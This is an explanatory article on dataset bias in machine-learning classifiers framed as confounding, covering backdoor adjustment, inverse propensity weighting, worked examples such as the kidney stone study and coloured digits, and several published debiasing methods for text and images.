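# Dataset bias as confounding, and interventional likelihood as a target for debiased classifiers

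## Spurious attributes, confounders and inverse weighting

In machine learning, dataset bias is a correlation in the training data between the label a classifier should predict and an input feature that should not determine that label. A classifier trained on such data often relies on the irrelevant feature and then fails where the correlation is absent. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have blue water in the background, while tortoises appear against many different backgrounds. A model can therefore do well using the water alone, whereas a marine biologist would look at the animal's feet or shell.

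One of the simpler remedies for dataset bias is to give unusual training examples more weight than usual ones. Medical statisticians do something very similar when they estimate a treatment's effect from the records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. Researchers disagree about how significant this similarity is.

### Coloured digits

The standard toy case is Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds in which each digit mostly appears on its own colour. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, split each image x into two parts, x = (u, b). The class attribute u is the part that should decide the label, here the shape of the digit. The bias attribute b, also called the spurious attribute, tracks the label in the training data but should not decide it. Here it is the background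 colour. The label y is the class that someone assigned to the image, so it is distinct from u, which is part of the image itself, although the two nearly always agree.

An invented dataset contains images of two digits, 0 and 1, in equal numbers, each on a red or green background. In 99% of the images, called bias-aligned, zeros appear on red and ones on green. The other 1%, called bias-conflicting, show zeros on green and ones on red. Each aligned combination makes up 49.5% of the data, and each conflicting combination 0.5%.

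Do and colleagues define dataset bias by the inequality p(u | b) ≠ p(u). In the example, a random image shows a zero with probability 0.5, but a random red image shows a zero with probability 0.99. Dataset bias differs from class imbalance, in which some classes are rarer than others. The two digits in the example are equally common, but the bias is still severe.

A classifier p_θ(y | x) is a function with adjustable parameters θ that turns an image into a probability for each label. Training usually adjusts θ to lower the cross-entropy, which for example n is

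−log p_θ(y_n | x_n),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. Averaged over the training set, this is the negative log-likelihood, so lowering it amounts to making the recorded labels as probable as possible under the model. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal.

A classifier could ignore shape and give probability 0.99 to the digit that usually goes with the colour. With natural logarithms, its loss would be about 0.01 on each aligned image and 4.6 on each conflicting one, averaging 0.056 over the training set. Answering 50–50 every time would give a loss of 0.693, so using colour alone removes more than nine tenths of that loss. A classifier that used shape and made no mistakes could reach zero, which is only 0.056 lower than the loss from using colour.

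The colour classifier is right 99% of the time on data drawn like the training set, so accuracy on such data barely distinguishes it from the shape classifier. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a balanced test set, in which colour is independent of digit. The colour classifier's accuracy falls to 50% there, while the shape classifier's stays at 100%. The drop is larger with more classes. Do and colleagues test on all ten digits, and 90% of their test images are bias-conflicting, so a classifier that had learned only colour would score about 10%.

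### Confounders and interventions

A confounder is a common cause of a treatment and an outcome. It makes the two correlate beyond any effect the treatment has on the outcome. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, illustrates this with Charig and colleagues' 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments, which included open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL), a newer and less aggressive procedure.

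| Stone size | Success with open surgery | Success with PCNL |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Surgery did better than PCNL on both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. As Glymour explains, doctors tended to use PCNL for the small, easy stones, which raised PCNL's overall success rate. Stone size influenced both which treatment a patient got and how likely any treatment was to work.

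The bottom row shows which patients recovered, but a patient choosing a treatment wants to know what each treatment would do to the same people. In the standard textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), association compares the outcomes of two separate groups, those who got the treatment and those who did not, while causation compares the outcomes of one whole population under two treatments. Causation is usually written with the do-operator. Let u stand for the treatment, b for stone size and y for success. Then p(y | u) is the success rate among patients who received u, and p(y | do(u)) is what the success rate would be if everybody received u.

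Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the second quantity from ordinary records by picturing the intervention as surgery on a causal diagram. Before the intervention, arrows run from b to u, from b to y and from u to y. Setting u by decree deletes the arrow from b to u, because stone size no longer has any say in the treatment. Two things survive the operation unchanged: the mix of stone sizes, p(b), and the way success depends on treatment and size together, p(y | u, b). In the altered world u and b are also independent, so the patients on each treatment have the same mix of stones as the population. Averaging over that mix gives

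p(y | do(u)) = Σ_b p(y | u, b) p(b).

This is the backdoor adjustment. Plain conditioning has almost the same form,

p(y | u) = Σ_b p(y | u, b) p(b | u),

and the whole difference lies in the last factor. Of the surgery patients, 25% had small stones; of the PCNL patients, 77% did. In the two groups together the figure is 51%, and the adjustment uses 51% for both. Surgery then comes out at 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49, or 83.3%, and PCNL at 77.9%. The order has reversed. (Pearl and colleagues run the same counts as a story about a drug and the patients' sex, and get 83.2% and 78.2% from rounded rates.)

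One may adjust for b if it meets the two conditions of the backdoor criterion. No variable in b may be an effect of u, and b must block every path between u and y that begins with an arrow into u. These "backdoor" paths can make u and y correlate, but they carry no effect of u. Stone size meets both conditions, since the treatment did not cause it and it blocks the only backdoor path in Glymour's diagram.

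The criterion can also rule out adjustment. Pearl and colleagues describe a drug that works partly by changing the patient's blood pressure, which is measured at the end of the study. Blood pressure is then an effect of the treatment, so adjusting for it gives a wrong answer, while the unadjusted success rates are right. A table of counts is not enough to distinguish this case from the kidney stone example. The analyst has to know or assume the direction of the causal arrows, which is far less obvious for images than for kidney stones.

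### From adjustment to weighting

The backdoor formula has a second form. Multiply and divide each term by p(u | b), and it becomes

p(y | do(u)) = Σ_b p(u, b, y) / p(u | b).

The denominator is the propensity. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) defines it as the probability of receiving a particular treatment given the observed covariates (the characteristics recorded before treatment). The paper proves that adjusting for this single number removes the bias due to all of those covariates.

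Because the new sum runs over the joint distribution that produced the data, one can estimate it with a weighted average over the records:

p(y | do(u)) = E[ 1(u_n = u) · 1(y_n = y) / p(u_n | b_n) ].

Each indicator 1(·) equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The first indicator restricts the average to patients who received the treatment in question. Without it, the sum would mix the outcomes of surgery with those of PCNL. The formula is known as inverse probability weighting, and the review *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives the same one for a two-valued treatment.

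Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 had surgery, a propensity of 0.244, so each of those 87 gets a weight of 1/0.244, or 4.10. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 had surgery, a propensity of 0.767, so each of those 263 gets a weight of 1.30. After weighting, the 81 surgical successes on small stones count as 332.4 and the 192 on large stones as 250.4. The total is 582.8 successes in a population of 700, which is 83.3% again.

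Each surgery patient with a small stone stands in for the three others who went to PCNL. Epidemiologists call the reweighted data a pseudo-population. UC Davis' *IP Weighting and Marginal Structural Models* explains that treatment in this pseudo-population is independent of the measured confounders. A randomized trial achieves the same independence by assigning treatment at random. *Causal Inference* explains that random assignment makes the groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected results would have been the same if the other group had been treated instead. Random assignment balances all patient characteristics on average, including those nobody recorded, whereas weighting balances only the characteristics used to compute the weights.

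Inverse weighting therefore relies on two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, given b, no other common cause links u and y. If surgeons also avoided operating on frail patients, and frailty affected recovery, weighting by stone size would not remove that confounding. Positivity means that every value of u occurs with every value of b. If no large stone had ever been treated with PCNL, weighting could not be used to estimate how well PCNL works on large stones. Rosenbaum and Rubin combine the two assumptions as strong ignorability. In their notation, the responses a patient would have under either treatment are independent of the treatment received, given the covariates, and the propensity lies strictly between zero and one. They add that the independence is "usually not known to hold in a nonrandomized experiment". An analyst can look for combinations of u and b that are missing from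 the data, but cannot confirm from the data that every confounder has been included.

### Weights for the digits

The same method applies to the coloured digits, with the digit's shape replacing the treatment and colour replacing stone size. Among red images, 99% are zeros and 1% are ones, and these proportions are reversed among green images. The propensity p(u | b) is therefore 0.99 for every aligned image and 0.01 for every conflicting one.

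| Digit and colour | Share of data | Propensity | One over propensity | The same, times p(u) | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on red | 49.5% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.505 | 25% |
| 1 on green | 49.5% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.505 | 25% |
| 0 on green | 0.5% | 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| 1 on red | 0.5% | 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 25% |

The weights 1/p(u | b) bring each cell to 50% of the original total, and the four cells together to 200%. Multiplying the weights by p(u), which is 0.5 for both digits, brings each cell to 25% and the total back to 100%. Because the two digits are equally common, this factor only halves the loss and does not change where its minimum is. Epidemiologists call weights with such a numerator stabilized. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* uses stabilized weights that change over time as patients start treatment.

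The factor p(u) matters more when the classes are unequal in size. The weights 1/p(u | b) give each cell the mass p(b), whatever the digit, so they break the link with colour but also make all digits equally common. The weights p(u)/p(u | b) give each cell the mass p(u) p(b), which breaks the link and keeps the original digit frequencies. This second weighting produces the balanced distribution in the strict sense, where the bias attribute is independent of the class and everything else about the training population is unchanged.

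With the stabilized weights, the average loss of the classifier that relies on colour rises from 0.056 to 2.31, more than three times the loss from always predicting 50–50, because half the weight now falls on images that it gets confidently wrong. Only 100 images in a training set of 10,000 have a colour that conflicts with the digit, so the weighted loss depends heavily on a few images. If the colour matched the digit in every image, positivity would fail and there would be no conflicting images to weight up.

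This assumes that the colours have been recorded. Often they haven't, and the weights must be estimated. Even with perfect weights, it is not obvious why weighting should work. Do and colleagues treat colour as a confounder, and argue that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of p(y | do(u)), averaged over the data. A simpler, non-causal explanation is that the weights make the training set resemble the balanced test set. A third possibility is that the weights only change how training runs. If the labels follow shape exactly, a classifier that uses shape alone has zero loss with or without the weights, so the weights may only steer training towards a solution that was already available.

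## Predicting with the confounder averaged out

*Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) used the backdoor formula to make text classifiers more robust, eight years before the work of Do and colleagues. The method fits a model that takes the confounder as an extra input, then averages over that input when making a prediction, so it needs no weights. Other researchers have since done much the same for images, usually without any record of the confounder. Causal bootstrapping, a separate line of work, resamples the training data to imitate an intervention on the label.

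### Text with a recorded confounder

One of Landeiro and Culotta's tasks is to tell from people's tweets whether they live in New York or Los Angeles. If most of the New Yorkers in the training data happen to be men, words that men use more often will predict New York, although they have nothing to do with the city. Here x is the set of words a person uses, y the city and b the person's gender. Many words reveal a person's gender, though gender is not itself part of the input, unlike a digit's background colour.

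The method needs b for the training examples only. It estimates p(y | x, b) by logistic regression, which adds up one coefficient for each word present, plus one for the gender, and converts the total into a probability. It also counts how common each gender is, which gives p(b). For a new user of unknown gender, it makes one prediction per gender and takes the average:

Σ_b p(y | x, b) p(b).

Suppose half the training users are men, and a set of tweets gets a probability of 0.8 for New York if a man wrote it and 0.6 if a woman did. The adjusted prediction is the average, 0.7. An ordinary classifier approximates Σ_b p(y | x, b) p(b | x) instead, so tweets that read like a man's get a prediction closer to 0.8.

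The Twitter dataset has 6,000 users, with equal numbers in each combination of city and gender. The second dataset has 50,000 IMDb film reviews. Its label is whether the review is positive, and its confounder is whether the film is horror. The third dataset consists of speeches in the Canadian Parliament. Its label is the speaker's party, Liberal or Conservative, and its confounder is whether that party is in government.

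For the tweets and the reviews, Landeiro and Culotta created the shift themselves. When sampling the data, they varied the share of New Yorkers among the men, for instance, from 10% to 90%, separately in the training and test sets. They kept the overall frequencies of label and confounder the same and changed no labels. The parliamentary data contain a real shift. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the language of government from the 36th will assign the wrong party in the 39th.

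They compared the adjustment with plain logistic regression and three other methods. Subsampling discards examples until all four combinations of label and confounder are equally common. Matching puts each example in a pair with another that has the same confounder value but a different label, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. The last method predicts label and confounder jointly and then sums over the confounder.

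In one dataset, the unadjusted classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the training and test sets diverged. Adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81% in one setting. A stronger version of the adjustment, which gives the gender input a value of 10 instead of 1, produced the best results. Under large shifts on Twitter, it did about 20 points better than plain logistic regression and matching, and up to 30 points better than the joint model. It lost at most about 2 points when there was no shift. Across the tweets and reviews, it beat plain logistic regression at 19 sizes of shift, lost at 8 and showed no significant difference at 5.

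Subsampling did about as well as the strong adjustment under the largest Twitter shifts, although it involves no averaging over gender. It did about ten points worse than the other methods on the film reviews, where balancing the four combinations meant discarding most of the data. In the parliamentary task, subsampling led by five to fifteen points when only five examples from the new parliament were available, but the adjustment had overtaken it by the time there were 58. The main advantage of adjustment over subsampling therefore seems to be that it keeps more of the examples.

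### Why the adjustment works

Landeiro and Culotta use undertraining to explain why adding two gender inputs makes much difference to a classifier with thousands of word inputs. Their logistic regression penalises large coefficients, so when one input predicts the label very well, the coefficients of weaker inputs that carry the same information shrink. They give the example of an early self-driving system that relied on a roadside ditch during training and then drove badly where there was no ditch. Their method deliberately uses the gender input as the strong predictor. This shrinks the coefficients of words such as "makeup" and "bestie", which would otherwise carry the information about gender, and the classifier then averages out the gender input at prediction. Giving the input a value of 10 strengthens the effect, because a much smaller coefficient, with a much smaller penalty, then has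 the same influence.

The fitted coefficients are consistent with this account. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, adjustment moved the coefficients of gendered words close to zero, while the coefficients of words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their size. Adjustment also prevented many sign reversals, in which a word points to one city in the data as a whole but to the other city among men and women separately, much as surgery looked worse overall but better for each size of kidney stone. Without adjustment, these reversals became more common in strongly biased data.

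Averaging over gender can move the point at which the classifier switches from one city to the other, but it cannot change the order in which the classifier ranks the users. This follows from a short calculation that is not in their papers. Let s be the total from the words, c_b the amount that gender b adds, and σ the function that converts a total into a probability. The adjusted prediction is Σ_b p(b) σ(s + c_b), which rises with s whatever p(b) is. Any improvement in the ranking therefore comes from the word coefficients, which training has already fixed.

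Landeiro and Culotta use the backdoor formula to make a prediction that controls for b, without claiming to estimate a causal effect. They write that they are "not attempting any causal interpretation", since it would be strange to say that using a word causes a person to have a label. Their follow-up paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), calls the diagram of words, label and confounder a "non-causal graph".

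### Where adjustment helps and where it hurts

In one of the 2018 paper's six datasets, the relation between label and confounder changes naturally over time. The task is to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, and the confounder is whether a tweet is about healthcare. Landeiro and Culotta trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from 2014 to 2016. Where the correlation between party and topic had changed most, by 0.4, the unadjusted classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.785 to 0.64, while the adjusted classifier scored about 0.08 higher.

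The method depends on good records of the confounder. On the Twitter data, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82 when every training user's gender was recorded correctly. Most of this gain disappeared as Landeiro and Culotta deliberately entered the wrong gender for more users.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also hurt performance. In a task on Yelp reviews, adjusting for the type of business improved the F1 score by up to 20%, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly lowered it. The reviews revealed little about gender, and a classifier trained to predict it reached an F1 score of only 0.64. In linear regression, the error from leaving out a confounder is the product of its association with the outcome and its association with the input. If the text barely depends on gender, there is almost no error to correct, and the extra inputs only make overfitting more likely.

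Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to medical text in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They combined 4,405 clinical notes from two sources, the University of Washington and an intensive care database called MIMIC. The task was to detect documented drug abuse, which appeared in 41.1% of the Washington notes but only 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. A classifier can exploit this difference by recognising where a note comes from. The researchers sampled training sets in which the two rates were 50% and 20%, and varied the ratio between the rates in the test sets.

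When positive cases became relatively more common in the MIMIC notes, adjustment raised the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 0.04 to 0.06 for a classifier that used sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). When the original difference between the sources grew larger, adjustment lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02. This loss is expected because the source of a note is then a better clue than it was in training, and the adjusted classifier uses it less. Ding and colleagues also used logistic regression, and their measure depends only on how the classifier ranks the notes. By the calculation above, averaging over the source cannot have affected their scores, so both the gains and the losses came from training with the source as an input. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) continues work on this problem with a software library for testing text classifiers when the relation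 between source and label changes.

### Images with an estimated confounder

Image datasets seldom record the confounder, so most methods for images estimate it. *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training* (Pereira, Verdelho and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers that detect breast cancer metastases in scanned tissue. Hospitals use different scanners and stains, and a classifier may rely on the resulting differences in colour.

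The method starts by training an ordinary classifier, which turns each scan into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. A clustering algorithm then groups the feature vectors of the training scans. The average of each cluster becomes one entry in a "confounder dictionary", in the hope that the clusters reflect visual biases such as staining. For each scan, the model computes how relevant each entry is and forms a weighted sum of the entries. It appends this sum to the scan's feature vector and predicts from the result.

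The dictionary stands in for the values of b in the backdoor formula, which now estimates p(y | do(x)) for the whole image x. An image with a red background can't also have a green one, so the data contain no examples of the same x with a different b. Text classifiers mostly avoid this problem, because a man and a woman can write the same tweet. To supply the missing cases, a dictionary method combines the features of one image with features from others, so its estimate of p(y | x, b) depends on how well the network handles these artificial combinations.

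Pereira and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

| Classifier | Dataset | AUC without adjustment | AUC with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | Camelyon16 | 0.711 | 0.920 |
| ABMIL | Camelyon17 | 0.790 | 0.852 |
| ABMIL with a graph of neighbouring patches | Camelyon16 | 0.923 | 0.910 |
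| ABMIL with a graph of neighbouring patches | Camelyon17 | 0.837 | 0.823 |

ABMIL cuts a scan into small patches and combines them without using their positions. The graph version also accounts for which patches are adjacent. In Camelyon17, each test set came from a hospital absent from the training data. Adjustment helped the plain classifier a great deal on Camelyon16, though that classifier's unadjusted AUC varied widely between test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Adjustment lowered the AUC of all four graph-based classifiers on both datasets.

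The contents of the dictionary may help to explain the failure. Pereira and colleagues found that, for one graph-based model, one cluster contained only normal tissue and the other only tumours. They take this as a sign that the model had already separated the classes well, but it also means that the entries in the "confounder dictionary" were the classes themselves. The clustering step can find tumours instead of stains, and averaging over tumours does not remove a confounder.

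*Casual [sic] Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds its dictionary from visual style. Each entry holds the means and standard deviations of image features within a group of similarly styled images. The network applies each entry's style in turn to the current image's features, averages the results, and mixes the average with the original features. It weights every style equally, whereas the backdoor formula weights each one by its frequency in the population.

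When trained on one set of digits and tested on four others, the best earlier method reached 82.52% accuracy, and adding the style method raised this to 84.36%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adding it to another base method raised accuracy from 68.07% to 71.00%. Most of the gain came from the part of the network that sorts images by style. Without any averaging over styles, accuracy was already 83.81% on the digits and 69.83% on PACS, so the averaging, which is the causal step, added 0.55 and 1.17 points. Li and colleagues average over styles only during training. At test time, the network makes an ordinary prediction from the image.

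### Moving the average inside the softmax

Computing the adjusted prediction exactly takes one prediction for each dictionary entry. Most of these methods save time with an approximation called the normalized weighted geometric mean. A neural network gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. If f(x, b) stands for the scores, the exact prediction is an average of probabilities,

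Σ_b p(b) softmax(f(x, b)),

and the approximation is the softmax of the average score,

softmax(Σ_b p(b) f(x, b)).

The second expression is a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that the classes sum to one. A weighted geometric mean raises each probability to the power p(b) and multiplies the results. Since the probabilities are exponentials of scores, this adds up the scores, each weighted by p(b). The approximation's error comes from using a geometric mean in place of an ordinary one. *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025), which uses the approximation to remove language bias, justifies it for functions that do not vary much with the confounder.

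That condition is awkward because adjustment matters most when predictions vary with the confounder. Suppose two backgrounds are equally common, and a classifier gives a digit a probability of 0.8 of being a zero on one and 0.7 on the other. The exact average is 0.750 and the approximation gives 0.753. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.5, the exact average is 0.745 but the approximation gives 0.909. The confident prediction dominates the approximation, although its confidence may come from the bias that the adjustment should remove.

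A further shortcut is to average the dictionary entries first and compute the scores once. This gives the same result only if the scores are linear in the confounder's features, as Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out for their own method in *CouCE*. Pereira and colleagues feed the averaged entries into a feed-forward network, which is generally not linear. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) names the geometric mean in its method for diagnosing skin lesions, but its formula avoids both shortcuts by averaging the softmax outputs, one for each dictionary entry.

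The choice of weights can matter more than the approximation. Yuan and colleagues work on image retrieval, where a network should place pictures of the same bird species or car model close together. They weight each background in their dictionary by its similarity to the current image, and describe the weights as an estimate of the probability of that background given the image, p(b | x). But the backdoor formula requires p(b), and averaging with p(b | x) gives the ordinary prediction p(y | x).

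In practice, their method is simpler than averaging. It uses the weighted backgrounds to reconstruct the part of an image's features that seems to come from the background, then penalises the network for any overlap between its features and this reconstruction. The dictionary component alone raised the share of searches whose first result was correct from 71.14% to 72.32% for birds and from 90.06% to 91.47% for cars. These gains come from suppressing background features, and explaining them doesn't require a causal diagram.

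### Resampling to imitate an intervention on the label

Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, use a different causal diagram, in which the label causes the image. This is natural in medicine, where a disease produces the signs seen on an X-ray. Mao and Little (2024), in *Mechanism Learning*, observe that classifiers typically predict causes from their effects.

The intervention is therefore on y. The target is the distribution of images if somebody set the label independently of the confounder,

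p(x | do(y)) = Σ_b p(x | y, b) p(b).

To imitate it, Little and Badawy resample the training data. For each label y, they draw from the images with that label, with probabilities proportional to 1/p(y | b_n). They draw as many images per label as the original data contained, which keeps the label frequencies unchanged. Any ordinary classifier can then train on the new dataset and predict without b at test time.

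On the coloured digits, this produces the same balanced mix as the weighting described earlier, with each green zero appearing about 50 times. The weights are inverse propensities with the label in place of the class attribute. Because label and shape nearly always agree, 1/p(y | b) and 1/p(u | b) are nearly equal, and intervening on the label gives almost the same training data as intervening on the shape.

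Little and Badawy tested the method on images of the digits 2 and 6 in which brightness tracked the digit. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, scored 96% on new data with the same bias but 58% on data without it. After causal bootstrapping, it scored above 90% on the unbiased data.

Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, applied causal bootstrapping to deep networks. One of their datasets combined chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford, with the hospital as the confounder. When hospital and diagnosis were strongly correlated in training, networks trained in the ordinary way did far worse on test data where the correlation was absent or reversed. Causal bootstrapping prevented this, as did repeating examples of the rarer combinations of hospital and diagnosis until the data were balanced. The two methods performed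 about equally well whenever the confounder was known.

The causal diagram makes a practical difference when the confounder is hidden. Causal bootstrapping can still work if the data include a mediator, a variable m through which the label affects the image and which the confounder influences only through the label. For brain scans, Mao and Little use the areas of bleeding that radiologists have marked. To fill a place with label y, the method may draw any example n, including one with a different label, with a weight proportional to

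p(m_n | y) / p(m_n | y_n),

and it gives the drawn image the label y.

Suppose a sign of disease is present in 95% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without. When the method picks an image to label as diseased, a healthy patient with the sign gets a weight of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a healthy patient without it gets 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The average weight over all healthy patients is 0.05 × 19 + 0.95 × 0.053, which is 1, and the average over diseased patients is also 1. The images under each new label therefore come from originally healthy and originally diseased patients in the same proportions as the whole dataset. As a result, the hidden confounder, which was correlated with the original labels, is not correlated with the new ones.

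In a synthetic test by Mao and Little, this raised a linear classifier's accuracy on unconfounded data from 78% to 83%. Gowda and colleagues found that the method also worked for deep networks with a hidden confounder, which makes simple balancing impossible. But they generated the mediator artificially, so it met the method's conditions by design. Photographs of birds or handwritten digits rarely come with a measured variable that meets those conditions.

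### Treatments, outcomes and confounders

The methods share a formula but apply it to different variables. Dictionary methods draw an arrow from the image to the label, while causal bootstrapping draws it from the label to the image. *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applies backdoor adjustment to sentences and attributes the bias to an unobserved confounder. Do and colleagues choose only the class attribute as the treatment. Any of these diagrams may not be right for a given dataset.

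| Method | Treatment | Outcome | Confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landeiro and Culotta (no causal claim) | Words of a text | Label | Recorded attribute, such as the author's gender |
| Ding and colleagues | Text of a clinical note | Label | Recorded source of the note |
| Tian and colleagues | Sentence | Label | Unobserved |
| Pereira and colleagues | Whole image | Label | Clusters of image features |
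| Li and colleagues | Whole image | Label | Estimated visual style |
| Yuan and colleagues | Whole image | Feature vector used for retrieval | Estimated background |
| Little and Badawy | Label | Whole image | Recorded attribute, such as brightness |
| Mao and Little | Label | Whole image or other features | Unobserved, with a recorded mediator |
| Do and colleagues | Class attribute | Label | Bias attribute |

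## The argument from an upper bound on interventional likelihood

The dictionary methods average a prediction over many backgrounds, so the network has to handle combinations of image and background that the data do not contain. Do and colleagues avoid this by changing only the training loss. They first show that the propensity p(u | b) is a factor in the ordinary loss and that dividing by it should remove the bias. They then argue that the weighted loss is an upper bound on the loss one would use to train a causal model.

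### The propensity inside the ordinary loss

Ordinary training averages the cross-entropy over images as they occur in the data. Each image is a pair (u, b), and its probability is p(b) p(u | b). Do and colleagues therefore write the ordinary loss as

E_{p(b) p(u | b)}[ −log p_θ(y | x) ].

This is like building the training set by picking a background first and then a digit to put on it. In the invented dataset of zeros and ones, when the background is red, the second step picks a zero 99 times out of 100. A classifier that fits these data also learns the pairing of digit and colour.

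Dividing each example's loss by p(u | b) cancels the factor for the second step:

E_{p(b) p(u | b)}[ −log p_θ(y | x) / p(u | b) ] = Σ_b p(b) Σ_u [ −log p_θ(y | x) ].

On any given background, every digit now counts equally.

One can also pick the digit first, which gives the same images the probability p(u) p(b | u). Class imbalance then appears in p(u), and dataset bias, which Do and colleagues prefer to call feature-correlation bias, appears in p(b | u). Dividing by p(b | u) would also break the link between digit and colour, but it requires estimating how probable a background is for a given digit, which is difficult when nobody has recorded the backgrounds or when they vary continuously. Do and colleagues sketch a generative model for this purpose. It represents images as points grouped by class, so that an image far from the centre of its class counts as unusual. Their main method uses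 p(u | b) instead.

Training can apply the weights through loss weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by its weight, or through weighted sampling, which draws each example with a probability proportional to its weight. The two have the same minimum in theory, but in practice sampling repeatedly shows the network the same few conflicting images. Do and colleagues found that loss weighting often worked better, which they attribute to the greater variety of images the network sees with loss weighting.

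### The class attribute as a treatment

In the causal version of the argument, u is the treatment, b the confounder and y the outcome. The dataset contains only images and labels, with both u and b hidden inside the image x. Do and colleagues assume unconfoundedness and positivity, under which the backdoor formula gives p(y | do(u)).

To turn this quantity into a training loss, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2022) define maximum interventional log-likelihood, a causal version of ordinary training, in *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*. They treat every training example as the result of an intervention, which requires two assumptions. Consistency means the recorded label is the one the example would have had if someone had deliberately set the treatment to its actual value. No interference means an intervention on one example does not affect the labels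 of the others. The probability of all the labels is then a product with one factor per example, so its logarithm is a sum, as in ordinary training.

Do and colleagues adopt this objective with the class attribute as the treatment. Their interventional loss, which they call NILL, is

E_n[ −log p_θ(y_n | do(u_n)) ],

where E_n is the average over the training examples.

Nguyen and colleagues minimise their version of this loss directly. They take the whole image as the treatment and assume that the confounders are hidden, so they adjust through a mediator, the part of the image that carries its meaning. Their method renders each image in the styles of three other training images, averages the classifier's predictions for these versions and the original, and takes the negative logarithm of that average.

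This is slow, because the method also averages when it classifies new images. On PACS, one version needed 107 seconds for testing, compared with 4 for an ordinary classifier. Averaging at test time seems essential. In an experiment with another version, averaging during training alone raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%, while averaging in both phases raised it to 86.8%. An upper bound that needs just one prediction per image would therefore save a lot of computation.

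### From backdoor adjustment to the weighted loss

The published derivation starts with three expressions for the true interventional distribution:

p(y | do(u)) = Σ_b p(y, u, b) / p(u | b)

= E_{p(u, b)}[ p(y | u, b) / p(u | b) ]

= E_{p(b)}[ p(y | u, b) ].

The first expression is the backdoor formula in inverse-weighted form. Do and colleagues get the second by factoring p(y, u, b) into p(y | u, b) p(u, b) and writing the sum as an average over the data, but they omit the indicator that fixes u at the chosen value. In the third, the propensity cancels a factor of p(u, b), leaving p(b) and therefore the ordinary backdoor average.

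The middle expression divides a probability by the propensity, and the weighted loss divides a cross-entropy by the propensity. Do and colleagues take this resemblance as a sign that the weighted loss has a causal meaning. To find the exact relation, they replace the true p(y | u, b) with the classifier's own prediction and take the negative logarithm:

−log p_θ(y | do(u)) = −log E_{p(b)}[ p_θ(y | u, b) ].

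The classifier's interventional prediction for a shape is its average prediction for that shape over all backgrounds. Computing it would require images of the same digit on every background, but a photograph shows the digit on only one.

Jensen's inequality deals with this by moving the logarithm inside the average:

−log E_{p(b)}[ p_θ(y | u, b) ] ≤ E_{p(b)}[ −log p_θ(y | u, b) ].

The inequality holds for any convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, such as −log. The value of such a function at the average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points.

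For example, the classifier that relies on colour alone gives the correct label for a zero a probability of 0.99 when the digit is red and 0.01 when it is green. The two colours are equally common, so the average probability is 0.5, and its negative logarithm is 0.693. Averaging the separate negative logarithms, 0.01 and 4.61, gives 2.31. A classifier that gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 on both colours would get 0.105 with either calculation.

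The right-hand side of the inequality is an average over backgrounds drawn from p(b), independently of the digit. In the training data, however, backgrounds and digits come in pairs. Dividing by the propensity is meant to correct for this:

E_{p(b)}[ −log p_θ(y | u, b) ] = E_{p(u, b)}[ −log p_θ(y | u, b) / p(u | b) ],

again without the indicator for u.

The last step is to average over the training examples. Do and colleagues do not average each example over all backgrounds, but use only the background that it came with. They describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate, an estimate from random draws, with a single draw. Since the image x_n consists of u_n and b_n, the quantity −log p_θ(y_n | u_n, b_n) is just the ordinary cross-entropy for that image. This gives the result:

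E_n[ −log p_θ(y_n | do(u_n)) ] ≤ E_n[ −log p_θ(y_n | x_n) / p(u_n | b_n) ].

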